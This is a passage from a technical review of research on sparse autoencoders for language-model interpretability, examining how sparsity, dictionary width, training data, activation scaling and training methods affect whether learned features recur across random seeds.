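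The model's size may help explain the collapse. Pythia 70M's activations have 512 dimensions, only twice the number of active features at k = 256. The spark condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, which is impossible in 512 dimensions once k exceeds 256. At k = 64, the condition applies to sets of only 128 directions, so it is much easier to meet. Real SAEs don't satisfy the theorem's other assumptions, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

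Song and colleagues argue that k can also be too low. They generated data from 40 features, with eight active at a time, and trained SAEs with k between 2 and 16. The learned features matched the true ones best at k = 8. The match worsened quickly below that value and more slowly above it, so they recommend setting k to roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times the estimated number of active features.

Their results on language models support this only in part. On Gemma, TopK's PW-MCC was highest at k = 80 and lower at the other values tried (20, 40, 160 and larger). On Pythia, it was highest at the lowest k tried, so the results don't show whether agreement would fall at even lower values. The team also warns that high agreement with poor reconstruction can mean that k is too low and the runs consistently miss the same things.

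### Too few active features can produce the wrong ones

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show how a low sparsity setting can produce features that mix several concepts. Suppose two perpendicular features each have strength one, and the second is active on half of the tokens where the first is. The SAE can use only one feature on each of these tokens. If that feature's direction matches the first feature, the average squared error is 0.5 (ignoring the constant offset). Tilting the direction about 32 degrees towards the second feature lowers the error to 0.19. Training therefore favors the mixed direction, even though the language model has no such feature.

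The researchers tested this with five true features in a 20-dimensional space, with an average of two active per input. They initialized an SAE with the true features but used BatchTopK to limit it to an average of 1.8 active features per input. Training moved the SAE away from the true features. Features that tended to fire with the first feature acquired some of its direction. When the researchers reversed the correlation, those features acquired a negative component of that direction instead. In a language model, a feature for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative component of a Harry Potter feature, because the two topics rarely appear together.

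A larger test had 50 true features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With a limit of 5 active features, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE built from the true features had an error of 4.88. A developer who picked the SAE with the lower error would have rejected the correct one. The researchers prove that the correct dictionary is not a local minimum when the limit is too low, so a better starting point or another seed will not help.

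Limits that were too high also caused mixing, but many features stayed correct, whereas limits that were too low damaged all of them. High limits were also easier to correct. SAEs that started at 20 active features and moved gradually to 11 recovered the true features, but those that started at 2 never fully did.

To find a good limit on active features for a real model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculated the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of features in a dictionary. Mixed features share components, which raises the average. In the toy model, the average was lowest at the correct sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active features. SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few SAE features. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active features, so the researchers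 think most are too sparse.

The evidence rules out very low numbers of active features more clearly than it identifies an exact optimum. On one layer of Gemma, the average cosine barely changed over a wide range. A single limit may also not suit every feature, since results at 750 active features suggested that the limit was too high for some and still too low for others. JumpReLU performed better when many features were active, probably because each feature has its own threshold.

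Features that recur across seeds can still be wrong. For BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song's team got the highest agreement between seeds at k = 80, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best probing results at k near 200. The two studies trained their SAEs differently, so the gap between these values is only approximate. Low k could plausibly give features that are both mixed and repeatable, because the correlations that cause the mixing come from the data and are the same for every seed. A developer who chose k only to maximise agreement could end up with worse features.

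### What a wider dictionary changes

A dictionary that is too narrow can cause the same kind of mixing. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how a dictionary with fewer features than the data can lower its error by merging correlated features, which is called hedging. Matryoshka SAEs may also hedge, since their smallest groups are narrow dictionaries. *HiPACE* (2026) cites a benchmark in which Matryoshka SAEs did best at moderate sparsity, but they were among the less repeatable SAE types in Song's tests.

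*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* offers a reason why wider dictionaries split broad features into specific ones. An optimal dictionary rarely contains both a broad feature and a specific one that fires only when the broad one does, but it can contain features that never fire together. Splitting turns such a nested pair into separate categories. Absorption does too, because the broad feature then fires only on cases that no specific feature covers.

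*Med-SegLens* (2026) shows the same pattern in a model that outlines structures in medical images. SAEs with 8 times as many features as activation dimensions learned broad features. At 32 times, the SAEs split these features up and had far more dead ones. The study settled on 16 times as the best compromise.

Feature splitting doesn't always reveal anything about the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives an artificial case in which 1,000 random directions have a lower combined error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two features. A new seed would produce different random directions, so a wide SAE can have a low loss and still be hard to reproduce.

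On Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell steadily as width increased. Gerasimov and colleagues tested three models and got a more mixed result:

| Model and layer | Stable at width 16,384 | Stable at 32,768 | Stable at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 45% | 44% | 43% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |
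| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51% | 57% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 46% | 53% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |

The stable share was lower at the largest width than at the smallest in seven of the nine settings, though in one of them the difference was only half a percentage point. It rose in the other two, the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. The sharpest change was at layer 7 of Pythia, where 47% of features were unstable at the largest width, up from 10% at half that width. Dead features could cause such a jump, but the shares alone aren't enough to confirm this.

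The number of stable features rose with width, even where the share of features that were stable fell. At layer 18 of Gemma, about 11,200 features were stable in the narrowest dictionary and 33,400 in the widest. A developer who wants a long list of reproducible features could train several wide dictionaries and keep only the features that recur. The longer list might not contain three times as many concepts, since some of the extra features may be pieces of the same broad feature.

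## How data, token budget and activation scaling change the features

Before training an SAE, a developer has to decide how much text to run through the language model, which text to use and how to scale the activations. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) studied the amount of data in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Pythia 160M and Qwen3 8B. Each language model read a stream of web text, and the team kept 1%, 5%, 10% or all of the activations, for budgets of 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. They then compared each smaller run with the 500-million-token run.

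### Reconstruction needs less data than features do

A BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 features, 80 of them active per token, learned to reconstruct Gemma's activations well from only 5 million tokens. The team replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and scored the model's next-token predictions on a scale where 1 matches the original model and 0 matches the model with those activations set to zero. The SAE scored 0.979 after 5 million tokens of training and 0.987 after 500 million.

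The features themselves took much longer to stabilize. The team matched features using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule, which requires the encoder and decoder matchings to give a feature the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

| Model and SAE type | Same partner at 5M tokens | Strict match at 5M | Strict match at 25M | Strict match at 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, ReLU | 76% | 28% | 41% | 47% |
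| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 67% | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| Qwen3 8B, ReLU | 70% | 19% | 25% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B, BatchTopK | 66% | 1% | 9% | 18% |
| Pythia 160M, ReLU | 74% | 24% | 29% | 32% |
| Pythia 160M, BatchTopK | 47% | 2% | 8% | 15% |

The "same partner" column drops the cosine requirement, so it is weak evidence of agreement. In one such pair on Gemma, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the feature from the small run fired on medical words, especially those about cancer, while its partner fired on mathematical expressions and code.

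The runs probably also shared their starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three example pairs from Gemma's ReLU SAEs, and in two of them both features occupy the same dictionary position (2782 and 1507), which would be very unlikely if the starting weights were unrelated. A laboratory using its own seed would then find fewer matches than the table shows. The ReLU figures may be especially inflated, because a feature that dies early in both runs can stay near the same starting direction and count as a match. Comparing two 500-million-token runs with different seeds would show how much agreement is possible.

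The paper also leaves unclear whether the small runs had less varied data or simply less training. It reports a fixed number of training steps across budgets and a single pass over each run's activations. These can't both be true with batches of 2,048, since 5 million activations fill only about 2,400 batches and 500 million fill about 244,000. The ReLU results suggest that the small runs lasted longer than 2,400 steps. The sparsity penalty takes 5,000 steps to reach full strength, yet at the strongest penalty on Gemma the smallest and largest runs ended with almost the same number of active features (83 and 84). Either the small runs reused activations or the team shortened the schedule.

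### When more data should make features agree

Ghosh's team proves that a run on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same features as a run on all of it, under four conditions:

- Both runs have the same objective, including the SAE type, the preprocessing and the weight given to each kind of activation.
- As the samples grow, the average loss on each approaches the loss over all the activations the model could produce.
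- Training gets close to the lowest possible loss on its sample.
- All dictionaries with the lowest loss over all possible activations have the same features, apart from their order.

The proof is that, with enough data, both runs minimise nearly the same loss and get close to its minimum, where only one set of features exists.

Random sampling satisfies the condition about the samples, and a careful developer can keep the objective the same. More data can't guarantee the other two conditions, because training may still get stuck, and ties between equally good dictionaries, as in the circle example, remain however much data the SAE sees. The theorem also applies only as the amount of data grows without limit, so a developer can't use it to judge whether 50 million tokens are enough.

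### Choosing unusual activations

The team also tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. This favours long activations. At 5 million tokens on Gemma, the chosen activations were 29% longer on average than those in the full stream, while random sampling left the average unchanged. Farthest-point sampling therefore changes the objective, and the theorem no longer applies.

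Random sampling gave better reconstruction, but farthest-point sampling gave higher automatic interpretation scores in 79% of comparisons. Part of that advantage may come from sparsity. With 5 million tokens and farthest-point sampling, a BatchTopK SAE meant to have 80 active features per token had only 51. BatchTopK's final threshold is set during training, so if the training activations have unusually large norms, the threshold will be too high for many ordinary activations. Sparser SAEs tended to get higher interpretation scores even when the sampling method stayed the same. On Gemma, the score for the 500-million-token ReLU SAEs rose from 0.71 with about 1,290 active features to 0.85 with 84.

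### How agreement between seeds grows with training

Gerasimov's and Lim's teams avoided the comparison between a short run and a long one by giving every seed the same number of tokens.

In GPT-2, the share of unstable features stopped falling at about 8%, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features kept rising, ever more slowly, up to 10 billion tokens. Longer training therefore kept making features that recurred in only some runs more stable, even after it had stopped helping those that almost never recurred.

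Lim and colleagues checked their Pythia 70M SAEs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. With 64 or 128 active features, the share of stable features rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, but with 256 it stayed near zero. Among features the team could label as stable or unstable, 15% were stable at 50 million tokens and 76% at 1 billion.

The signs of a stable feature also change during training. Lim's team fitted a classifier at 50 million tokens that separated stable from unstable features at that point with an AUROC of 0.937. At 1 billion tokens, the same classifier scored 0.697, while one fitted at 1 billion tokens scored 0.869. Developers therefore can't rely on an early checkpoint to pick the features that will last.

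These curves also make Ghosh's results harder to interpret, because the reference dictionary may not have settled after 500 million tokens. Some features from the small runs may fail to match because the reference needed more training.

Training length can also vary under the same token budget, because a run can reuse activations. Delisle and Tan collected only 5 million activations per model but drew 20,000 batches of 4,096 from them, so each activation was used about 16 times on average. In their GPT-2 runs, 47% of features had a match in another run. Ghosh's strict matches at 5 million tokens never exceeded 28%, but those runs were compared with a dictionary trained on far more data, while all of Delisle and Tan's runs used the same sample. Repeated training on a small sample may make runs agree with one another but not with a run trained on more text.

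### The choice of text

Text that a language model handles badly might make its SAE features less repeatable. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this by having each model generate SAE training text from only the start-of-document marker. They then trained TopK SAEs with two seeds on each corpus, using 100 million tokens for most models, and counted one-to-one decoder matches with a similarity of at least 0.7.

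Training SAEs on text generated by the model itself worked fairly well compared with using instruction datasets, which the Pythia models had not been trained to follow. On Pythia 2.8B, SAEs from the two seeds shared 29% of features when trained on self-generated text, about 22% on two of the instruction datasets and 13% on the third, FLAN. On Pythia 1.4B, only FLAN was clearly worse, at 61% compared with 71% for the rest. For each model, the SAEs also shared more features when trained on its own text than on the other model's. The share for Pythia 2.8B fell from 29% to 23% when Pythia 1.4B generated the text.

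Self-generated text had no such advantage over ordinary web corpora:

| Model | The Pile | FineWeb | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 54% | 52% | 53% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemma 2B | 39% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 9% | 9% |

Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models know. If so, variety may matter as well as familiarity, and text a model writes without a prompt could easily be less varied. But most differences between corpora are only a few percentage points, and two seeds are too few to tell whether such small gaps are real. The differences between models are much larger. The low figures for the biggest models may partly reflect short training, since Delisle and Tan found 66% on Llama 3.1 8B with many passes over a smaller sample, though their SAEs and matching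 rule also differed.

Cho's scores compare two seeds on the same corpus, so they don't measure whether a feature learned from the Pile also appears in a dictionary trained on FineWeb. On GPT-2 small, changing the corpus can alter a dictionary more than changing the seed. Researchers who switch corpora should therefore match features between the two dictionaries directly, even if each corpus gives repeatable features across seeds.

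### The order of the text

Most seed comparisons keep the order of the text fixed. Lim's team suspects that this raised its average best cosines, which were 0.75 to 0.80 across four models. Gerasimov's team kept a store of 262,144 activations, drew 8,192 of them at random for each step, and used the same random draws in every run.

Delisle and Tan's results suggest that batch order has no large effect on how many features match between runs. In their default GPT-2 runs, each seed changed both the starting weights and the batch order, and 46.6% of features had a match. In a separate experiment with the order fixed, 45.8% did. The comparison is rough because the two experiments counted active features and paired runs slightly differently, but a large effect should still have been visible.

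Data order may matter more when an SAE sees each activation only once. Delisle and Tan's runs repeatedly returned to the same sample, so no passage appeared only at the start or only at the end. In a single pass, the last passages can have a different influence from the first because many developers lower the learning rate towards the end. A clean test would keep the starting weights and the text fixed, shuffle the order, and compare the effect with that of changing the seed.

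### What scaling does to the features

An SAE minimises squared error, so large activations affect what it learns more than small ones. A token whose activation vector is ten times as long as another's can contribute a hundred times as much error. Gao's rule of scaling every activation to the same length removes this imbalance. Subtracting the mean removes what all activations share, but some directions may still vary much more than others.

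Whitening removes those differences too. The developer calculates the covariance matrix of the activations and factors it as $EDE^\top$, where the columns of E are the directions of greatest variation and D holds the variance along each. An activation x with mean μ then becomes

$$z = D^{-1/2}E^\top(x-\mu)$$

The entries of z are uncorrelated and all have variance one. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on activations whitened this way from Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Whitening raised the average accuracy with which a single feature detects a given concept from about 0.755 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. Explained variance fell by about four percentage points. Whitening gives every direction equal weight, and Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that the SAE uses some of its capacity on directions that are only noise.

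They also argue that whitening makes training less sensitive to the starting weights. They support this with a simulation of two features in two dimensions, where they tried every pair of feature directions on a fine grid. The true directions gave the sparsest description only after whitening. This is a good reason to expect better features, but a two-dimensional example can't establish that training with different seeds will produce more similar features on a language model.

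Whitening could create ties between dictionaries, because it turns an ellipse into a circle. Sarawatula and Klindt probably avoid this problem because they undo the whitening before calculating reconstruction error, so the error still depends on the original shape. Measuring the error on the whitened activations instead would change the training objective.

Whitening also affects comparisons between dictionaries. Suppose activations vary ten times as much along one axis as along the other. Two perpendicular features in the whitened space, (1, 1) and (1, −1), become (10, 1) and (10, −1) in the original space. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98, so they would pass the 0.7 threshold only in the original space. Researchers who whiten activations therefore need to report which space they used for matching.

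### Massive activations

Different runs rebuild the direction dominated by massive activations from different features, and a small example shows how.

Suppose an activation has size a along a dominant direction v. A single feature along v can reconstruct it. Two features at 60 degrees to v can also reconstruct it, with directions 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where u is perpendicular to v. If both have strength a, the u parts cancel and the sum is av. Another run can replace u with a direction perpendicular to both u and v, and its features will then have a cosine similarity of 0.25 to the first pair. Removing one feature of a pair removes half of the v part and leaves a u part that no longer cancels. The squared error is a², the same as if both features were removed, so each one looks very important.

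Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such features in each model, about 1% of the live features. At most 2.6% of them had a match in another run. Four of the ten dictionaries had a single feature that lay mostly along the dominant direction, and Gemma 2 2B had two. These dominant-direction features recurred in every run.

An L1 penalty should discourage the cancelling pairs, because two features of strength a incur twice the penalty of one. To test this, Delisle and Tan added the penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2. Among the 50 features whose removal did the most damage, the share with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Across the whole dictionary, the share with a match rose from 46% to 57%. On Pythia 1.4B, a stronger penalty raised the whole-dictionary share from 62.5% to 79% but made reconstruction slightly worse.

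This is good evidence that the lack of a penalty makes TopK features depend more on the seed, and not only those near the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan also found that ReLU SAEs, which always have the penalty, were more repeatable than TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, at 78% compared with 49%. Song's team found the opposite on that model, but Delisle and Tan counted only live features, so it now seems more likely that dead features lowered Song's ReLU score.

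Massive activations can also make reconstruction look better than it is. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. If that direction holds a share w of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total.

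Small preprocessing choices can greatly affect how much of the problem remains. In Llama 3.1 8B, the massive activations occur mainly at the first token, and dropping that position cut the dominant direction's share of variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the share was still 99.7% after the first position was dropped. Ghosh's team removed the marker that begins each text and filtered out activations more than ten times a reference length. Lim's team kept the first position, where activations in GPT-2 are 34 times as long as the median. Two laboratories can therefore train on very different activations even if they use the same model, layer and text.

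Removing the dominant direction before training, as Delisle and Tan did, also improves reconstruction if the developer adds the direction back afterwards. On Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced the error outside that direction by 38%, about as much as whitening did (39%). But whitening raised the total error to 2.4 times its original value, while their method lowered it. Researchers with a finished dictionary can exclude from the importance ranking any features that point even slightly along the dominant direction. Doing so raised the share of top-50 features with a match to between 77.5% and 96%.

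The ranking also depends on how researchers remove a feature. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's activation with another of its positive values instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 features in GPT-2 had a match without any correction, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia 1.4B. The choice of ablation method therefore explains the missing matches much better in GPT-2 than in Pythia 1.4B.

### Precision, batches and learning rate

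Laboratories also differ in settings that rarely get much attention:

| Setting | Ghosh and colleagues | Delisle and Tan | Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations per training step | 2,048 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
| Learning rate | Falls over the last 20% of training | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Precision of the language model | 32-bit for Pythia, bfloat16 for Gemma and Qwen | float16, but bfloat16 for Gemma | – |

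Float16 and bfloat16 both store a number in 16 bits, but bfloat16 can hold much larger numbers and rounds them more coarsely. Near 1,000, bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 4, so a small contribution added to a massive activation may disappear. Float16 can't go above 65,504. When Delisle and Tan removed 50 features from Qwen at once, the calculation overflowed in float16 and they had to repeat it in bfloat16. In a smaller check on GPT-2, they recalculated one importance ranking in 32-bit precision and got the same top 50 features. This suggests that precision didn't distort the ranking, but both calculations used the same trained SAE, so the check doesn't test whether precision changes which features an SAE learns.

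How developers shuffle activations may matter most for BatchTopK, where all tokens in a batch share a fixed number of active features. If many tokens in a batch come from one unusual document, they can leave fewer active features for the other tokens. A small activation buffer makes such batches more likely because it holds fewer documents at a time.

All three teams kept precision, batch size and learning rate fixed across the seeds they compared, so their agreement figures don't include the effects of changing those settings. A laboratory could measure these effects by changing one setting at a time while keeping the starting weights and text the same. It would also need a few runs that differ only in seed, to judge whether a drop in agreement is large or small.

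## Training methods that make features more repeatable

Delisle and Tan made TopK features more repeatable just by adding an L1 penalty. Other researchers have changed the training more, by restricting the SAE's weights, building its directions from data, imposing an order on the features, or combining several runs.

### Penalising and constraining the weights

An L1 penalty acts on feature strengths. The researchers behind *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* instead penalised the weights, by adding this term to the loss:

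$$\lambda\left(\lVert W_{enc}\rVert^2+\lVert W_{dec}\rVert^2\right)$$

They kept every decoder direction at length one, which makes the decoder part constant, so the penalty only shrinks the encoder.

They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M with three seeds. The penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict encoder-and-decoder rule from under 2% to about 35%, but it also killed about 90% of the dictionary. With 40 active features per token, about 1,700 of 16,384 features survived, so the number of shared features rose much less than the share did, from at most about 330 to about 600. The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about as many features as survived would learn much the same ones, but they didn't train one.

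The baseline was also weak, since fewer than 10% of the ordinary SAE's features had a decoder match. The penalty raised this to about 50%, but Lim's team got 64% on the same language model with no weight penalty and a dictionary half as wide.

The penalty seemed to help with steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the activations while the model writes, but this result depends on leaving out features that had no valid description. GPT-5.1 judged that the text moved towards the feature's description in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without. The 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE, while none were left out for the other SAE. If those 115 count as failures, the penalised SAE's rate falls to 8.0%, and chance could explain the remaining difference.

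Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain each feature's encoder row w and decoder direction d so that their inner product is always one. Training adjusts a free vector a, from which the SAE computes

$$w = a+\frac{1-a\cdot d}{\lVert d\rVert^2}\,d$$

If the input is z times d and the bias is zero, the encoder then returns exactly z. The encoder row and d can still point in different directions, because a longer row at a wider angle to d can also have an inner product of one with it. Weight tying, an older method that forces the two to be identical, made reconstruction worse in the same experiments.

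Unlike the weight penalty, aligned training left almost no dead features, and it improved reconstruction on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. It also raised the similarity between seeds on Gemma, and the difference appeared early in training. Some of that gain may come from having fewer dead features, because the similarity score covers the whole dictionary, including dead features.

### Building directions from data

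Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, require each feature direction to be a weighted average of real activations. Using every activation would be too expensive, so they group the activations into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres C:

$$D = WC+\Lambda$$

Each row of D is a feature direction. The weights in each row of W are non-negative and add up to one, and Λ allows a small deviation whose size the developer limits. With centres at (4, 0) and (0, 4) and no deviation, a feature could be (1, 3) but not (−1, 3). Tying directions to real data in this way is meant to make them vary less between runs.

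On the vision model DINOv2, features matched one-to-one between runs had a mean cosine similarity of 0.93 for the archetypal SAE and 0.54 for a TopK SAE. Both SAEs explained about 89% of the variance. An older method, convex matrix factorisation, was just as repeatable but explained only 55%.

Brzozowski and Chung traced this agreement to the starting point. Every run used the same cluster centres, and W began as the identity matrix, so each feature started at a centre and the decoders were identical before training began. When they gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia 160M, the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens, the mean nearest-neighbour cosine for these SAEs had reached about 0.65, compared with 0.83 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

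Despite this criticism, archetypal features may be better in other ways. Fel's team made collages of four objects drawn from sets of 9 to 20, and measured how accurately the best single feature detected each object. Archetypal SAEs scored about 95% and TopK SAEs 81% to 83%. The TopK result is poor, because a feature that never fired would score 56% to 80%, depending on the size of the set. Clustering alone scored 77%, which suggests that the cluster centres don't account for the whole gain.

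All of Fel's experiments used vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text activations and could not get competitive reconstruction.

### Ordering features and setting their frequencies

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, extend the nested groups of Matryoshka SAEs to every position in the dictionary. Their ordered SAE minimises

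$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{F}p(\ell)\,\lVert h-\hat h_\ell\rVert^2$$

where ĥ_ℓ is the reconstruction from the active features among the first ℓ, and p(ℓ) is the weight on that cut-off. The most useful features should move to the front, because the early positions count in nearly every term.

A fixed order makes dictionaries easier to compare, but it can't directly raise a one-to-one matching score, since matching ignores order. Any gain must come from the loss favouring one set of features over another. In a synthetic test with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, the mean cosine similarity between runs was 0.57 for ordinary TopK SAEs and 0.66 for ordered SAEs, and the match to the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. In a second synthetic test, based on one by Song's team, ordered SAEs were only as consistent as TopK SAEs and reconstructed the data less well.

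The results on language models are mixed. On Gemma 2 2B, the early features of the ordered SAE were more repeatable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the advantage over the version with random group sizes disappeared somewhere between 1,024 and 2,048 features. Across all 4,096 features, the ordered SAE agreed less between seeds than either Matryoshka version. On Pythia 70M, it fell behind the random-group version after about 128 features. Ordered training also takes more compute, and on Gemma it gave slightly worse reconstruction.

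In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) control how often features fire. They split the dictionary into ten groups and give each a target frequency, from 10% of tokens down to 0.1%. Every 50 training steps, the algorithm lowers the bias of any feature that fires more often than its target, which makes it harder to activate, and raises the bias of any that almost never fires. The target is therefore mostly an upper limit on how often a feature fires. They proved that a simplified version with one group recovers the true features when the data follow the statistical model assumed in the proof.

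On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK, and its features agreed better across three seeds. SAEs with a plain L1 penalty reconstructed less well, but their features agreed even better in three of the four comparisons. These comparisons covered only the top 0.3% or 0.05% of features, ranked by peak activation or by how distinctive the peak was. That is about 200 or 33 features in a dictionary of 66,000, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the rest.

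### Training several SAEs together

Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, make agreement part of the loss. They train N SAEs side by side and add a penalty that falls as the SAEs become more similar:

$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\text{MMCS}(W^{(i)},W^{(j)})\right)$$

MMCS is the mean maximum cosine similarity between two dictionaries. Mutual feature regularisation uses MMCS and also restarts any SAE that has too many inactive features early in training.

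The method lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 by up to 21%, although those SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens. On synthetic data, restarting produced most of the improvement, since adding the penalty changed the final error by only 2.4%.

The loss directly rewards agreement between SAEs trained this way, so their agreement is no evidence that their features are real. A proper test would be to train two separate groups of SAEs, with no penalty between the groups, and compare one SAE from each.

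### Combining finished runs

A developer can also leave the training alone and combine its results. *Naive bagging*, one of the methods in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), averages the reconstructions of J SAEs that differ only in their starting weights. If h̄ is the average reconstruction, its error is

$$\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2=\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\lVert h-\hat h_j\rVert^2-\frac{1}{J}\sum_j\lVert\hat h_j-\bar h\rVert^2$$

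The first term on the right is the average error of the separate SAEs, and the second measures how much they disagree. The ensemble's error is never higher than that average, and the gap is largest when the SAEs disagree most.

Better reconstruction doesn't make the features more repeatable. Averaging eight SAEs, each with 16,384 features and 64 active per token, is equivalent to using one dictionary of 131,072 features with up to 512 active. This dictionary contains about eight copies of each stable feature, along with every run's unstable features.

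To remove duplicates, Gerasimov and colleagues go through the features of several GPT-2 SAEs one by one and keep a feature only if its cosine similarity to every feature already kept is below 0.7. They then estimate how often each kept feature reappears across the runs, build a new SAE from the 16,384 that reappear most often, and train it for about 2 million more tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary sampled evenly from the pool came close, while one built from the least frequent features did worse than an SAE trained from random weights for the same 2 million tokens. The team also ran SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests:

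| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automatic interpretation | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Disrupting one concept while sparing others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The pooled SAE was slightly better at the first two and worse at the last two, which test interventions.

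Pooling requires several full training runs, but the extra computation probably doesn't fully explain why it works. Training a single SAE on as many tokens as ten source SAEs use in total did not remove its unstable features. Stable features already dominated the pooled selection with a modest number of sources.

The 0.7 rule also has a drawback. It drops one feature from any pair that passes the threshold, even if a single run learned both and they fire on different text.

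### Agreement can be wrong

A training constraint can make runs agree without making their features represent the model more accurately. As an extreme example, if every laboratory used the same list of random directions as its dictionary, the dictionaries would match perfectly but contain nothing the language model had learned.

Less extreme versions appear in experiments. Marks and colleagues trained two ordinary SAEs on synthetic data with 512 known features and found a cluster of up to about 15 features per SAE that were similar in both runs but matched no true feature. In Wang and colleagues' first synthetic test, ordinary SAEs resembled one another (0.57) more than they resembled the true features (0.48). The same team trained pairs of ordered SAEs with the same seed but different text and found a mean matched cosine similarity of 0.8. The team suspects the later features had barely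 moved from their shared starting directions.

Agreement between runs is still useful evidence when nothing in the set-up forces it. Across all features in Marks's synthetic test, similarity between the two runs correlated at 0.63 with similarity to the true features. The features in the false cluster also fired unusually rarely, so checking firing frequency would have flagged many of them.

Brzozowski and Chung use "stabilisation" only for runs that start far apart and converge. A shared start can't explain why these runs end up similar, but the similarity could still come from a bias in the loss that pulls every run towards the same wrong features. Setting the number of active features too low creates such a bias and produces the mixed features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe.

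For real models, the best check is to test features on something the method did not optimise, as steering, SAEBench and Fel's collages do. Gerasimov's control with an untrained language model would also help. If agreement rises as much in the untrained model as in the trained one, the agreement probably comes from the method.

### What selection can throw away

Selecting for recurrence could also remove rare features that matter, such as one for an unusual but dangerous behaviour, because unstable features tend to be rarer than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found some evidence that selection removes useful directions. In one pooled SAE, every feature had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the final training, but some fell below that afterwards, which suggests that less repeatable directions help reconstruction.

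The same team's masking tests favour selection, but they measured average effects over ordinary text, which a rare feature can barely change. The drop in the two intervention scores is also a slight reason for caution, although SAEBench mostly tests common concepts.

Pooling features from several runs could help find rare ones if developers kept the whole pool. A feature that each run learns with probability 0.3 has a 97% chance of appearing in at least one of ten runs, but selecting only the most frequent features discards it. A developer could instead publish the full list with each feature's reappearance probability, use the stable features by default, and test the others individually when a safety question depends on them.

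### No comparison on equal terms

Nobody has compared all these methods under the same conditions. Their published tests use different models, scores and baselines:

| Method | Model | Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Pythia 70M | Live features with encoder and decoder matches | About 35%, against under 2% for TopK |
| Aligned training | Gemma 2 2B | Mean nearest-neighbour cosine | Higher than standard training |
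| Archetypal | DINOv2 | Mean one-to-one cosine, shared start | 0.93, against 0.54 for TopK |
| Ordered | Gemma 2 2B | Mean one-to-one cosine | Above Matryoshka for early features, below it overall |
| Frequency groups | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Selected features matched in both other runs | Above TopK, usually below L1 |
| Pooling | GPT-2 | Reappearance probability | Few unstable features |

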